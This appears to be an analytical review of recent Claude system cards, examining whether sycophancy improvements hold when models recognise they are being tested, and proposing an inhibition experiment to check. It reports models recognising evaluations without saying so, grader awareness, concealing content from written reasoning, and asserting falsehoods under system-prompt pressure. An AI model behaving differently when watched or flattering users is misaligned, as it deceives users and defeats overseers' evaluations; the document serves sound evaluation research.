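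Pilot use provides more direct evidence on sycophancy for Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. People at the company found it less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, and cooler and more reserved in personal conversations. Outside testers broadly agreed, according to Anthropic. These are impressions rather than measurements, and a cooler tone can make a model seem less deferential than it is. But they agree with the evaluations, and testers can notice problems that evaluations miss. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

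### What the Sonnet 5 card found

Anthropic reports a marked improvement in sycophancy for Sonnet 5, based partly on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated belief when a user or a system prompt pushes it to. Sonnet 5 did so on 3.1% of 904 prompts, compared with 13.3% for Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic used the public MASK prompts, and a model may be more likely to recognize prompts that have circulated on the internet.

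Remarks about being tested also appeared more often in Sonnet 5's output than in that of earlier models. They appeared in about 6% of Sonnet 5's simulated audits, generally in the most extreme scenarios. That figure isn't comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 13%, because Anthropic had changed the scenarios and the models that ran them.

Anthropic looked for unstated recognition by comparing simulated audits with real coding sessions from inside the company. The first of two measures combined three directions: one for testing versus conversation, one for whether anyone is monitoring the outputs, and one for behaving differently when observed. For each transcript, the researchers sampled 300 tokens from the model's turns, took the highest score along each direction, and averaged the three scores. For the second measure, they asked the model at the end of each transcript how likely it was to be a synthetic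 evaluation. They evaluated both measures by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen audit scores higher than a randomly chosen real session.

Both measures most easily identified audits in which another model had invented the scenario and simulated every message and tool result. The measures gave different results on more realistic audits. The internal measure could not tell real coding sessions apart from audits built from them, but the model's own ratings could to some extent. However, the ratings failed to identify audits that ran invented scenarios in a real coding environment.

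According to the card's summary, the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage. The detailed results support this for fully simulated conversations, but not for the most realistic audits. They provide little evidence about sycophancy, because the real sessions involved coding, while people usually seek flattery or reassurance in a chat. Simulated chats about a quarrel or a business plan are probably in the group that is easiest to recognize as tests, but Anthropic didn't compare them with real chats of the same kind.

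Anthropic warns that the directions behind the internal measure may pick up unrelated concepts, which would make any such comparison less reliable. Some of the real sessions contained replies from a different model, and these scored higher for test recognition on the internal measure than sessions with Sonnet 5's own replies. Sonnet 5's ratings showed the opposite pattern, so something other than realism must affect at least one of the two measures.

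Anthropic's summary adds that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behavior. This judgment probably rests on experiments with earlier models, because Anthropic measured whether Sonnet 5 recognizes tests but did not suppress that recognition in the section on evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness could still have an effect of any size on sycophancy in Sonnet 5.

### Findings on other recent models

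Sonnet 5's results are part of a wider pattern. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos 5's recognition of tests was significant and not always stated. That report included another inhibition experiment, as the Mythos Preview card had. Even counts of stated recognition are uncertain. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, notes that Anthropic found more stated recognition than in Opus 4.7, while data from Petri, an open-source audit tool, suggested less.

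Mythos 5 also showed grader awareness, the recognition that something will score its work. This awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. When Anthropic steered against it, the model communicated differently in coding environments. Grader awareness could matter for sycophancy because fixes often train the model against a judge that penalizes flattery. A model could learn to be frank when it expects a judge but still try to please users. The coding result is a reason to test for this, but it isn't evidence that it has happened.

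The summary of the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 doesn't mention evaluation awareness, so it doesn't revise the Sonnet 5 findings. Anthropic does report that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows system prompts that ask it to assert low-harm falsehoods. Mythos 5.1 is also among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. If later models share that ability, their not mentioning a test will be weaker evidence that they didn't recognize one.

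### A decisive test for sycophancy

A decisive experiment would apply the same inhibition while the model responds to sycophancy prompts and to real user conversations. The real conversations are needed to tell whether any increase in sycophancy occurs because the model no longer recognizes a test or because the inhibition impairs its judgment. Anthropic scored sycophancy in one inhibition experiment, on Claude Opus 4.5, so the measurement is feasible.

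Let $S$ be the rate of sycophancy, and let a star mark the inhibited model. The effect that belongs to recognition is the rise on test prompts beyond any rise in real conversations:

$$D = (S^*_{\text{test}} - S_{\text{test}}) - (S^*_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{real}})$$

The invented rates below show what three explanations would predict.

| Explanation | Test prompts | Test prompts, inhibited | Real conversations | Real conversations, inhibited | $D$ |
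|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the test hid the sycophancy | 5% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 20 points |
| Inhibition impairs judgment in general | 5% | 25% | 5% | 25% | 0 |
| The improvement doesn't depend on recognition | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 |

Test prompts alone cannot distinguish the first two explanations, and published inhibition experiments on misconduct have this problem. Comparing test prompts with real conversations without inhibition would not settle the question either, because real users differ from simulated ones in many ways. For example, they may raise harder topics or give better reasons. If inhibition closes the gap between test prompts and real conversations, recognition is the likelier cause.

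The experiment also has to confirm that recognition of the test fell, preferably with a measure that wasn't used to choose the inhibited direction. Otherwise, the third row could describe a model that still recognized the test. The researchers should again use random features as a control. They should also score agreement with correct claims, so that a general rise in agreeableness isn't mistaken for hidden sycophancy, and score false claims, opinions and praise separately.

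The choice of real conversations matters too. In Anthropic's earlier test on 260 real turns, transcripts that contained another model's replies scored higher on Sonnet 5's internal measure of test recognition, even though they were real. A safer test would use conversations between the tested model and consenting pilot users, and regenerate the model's last reply with and without inhibition.
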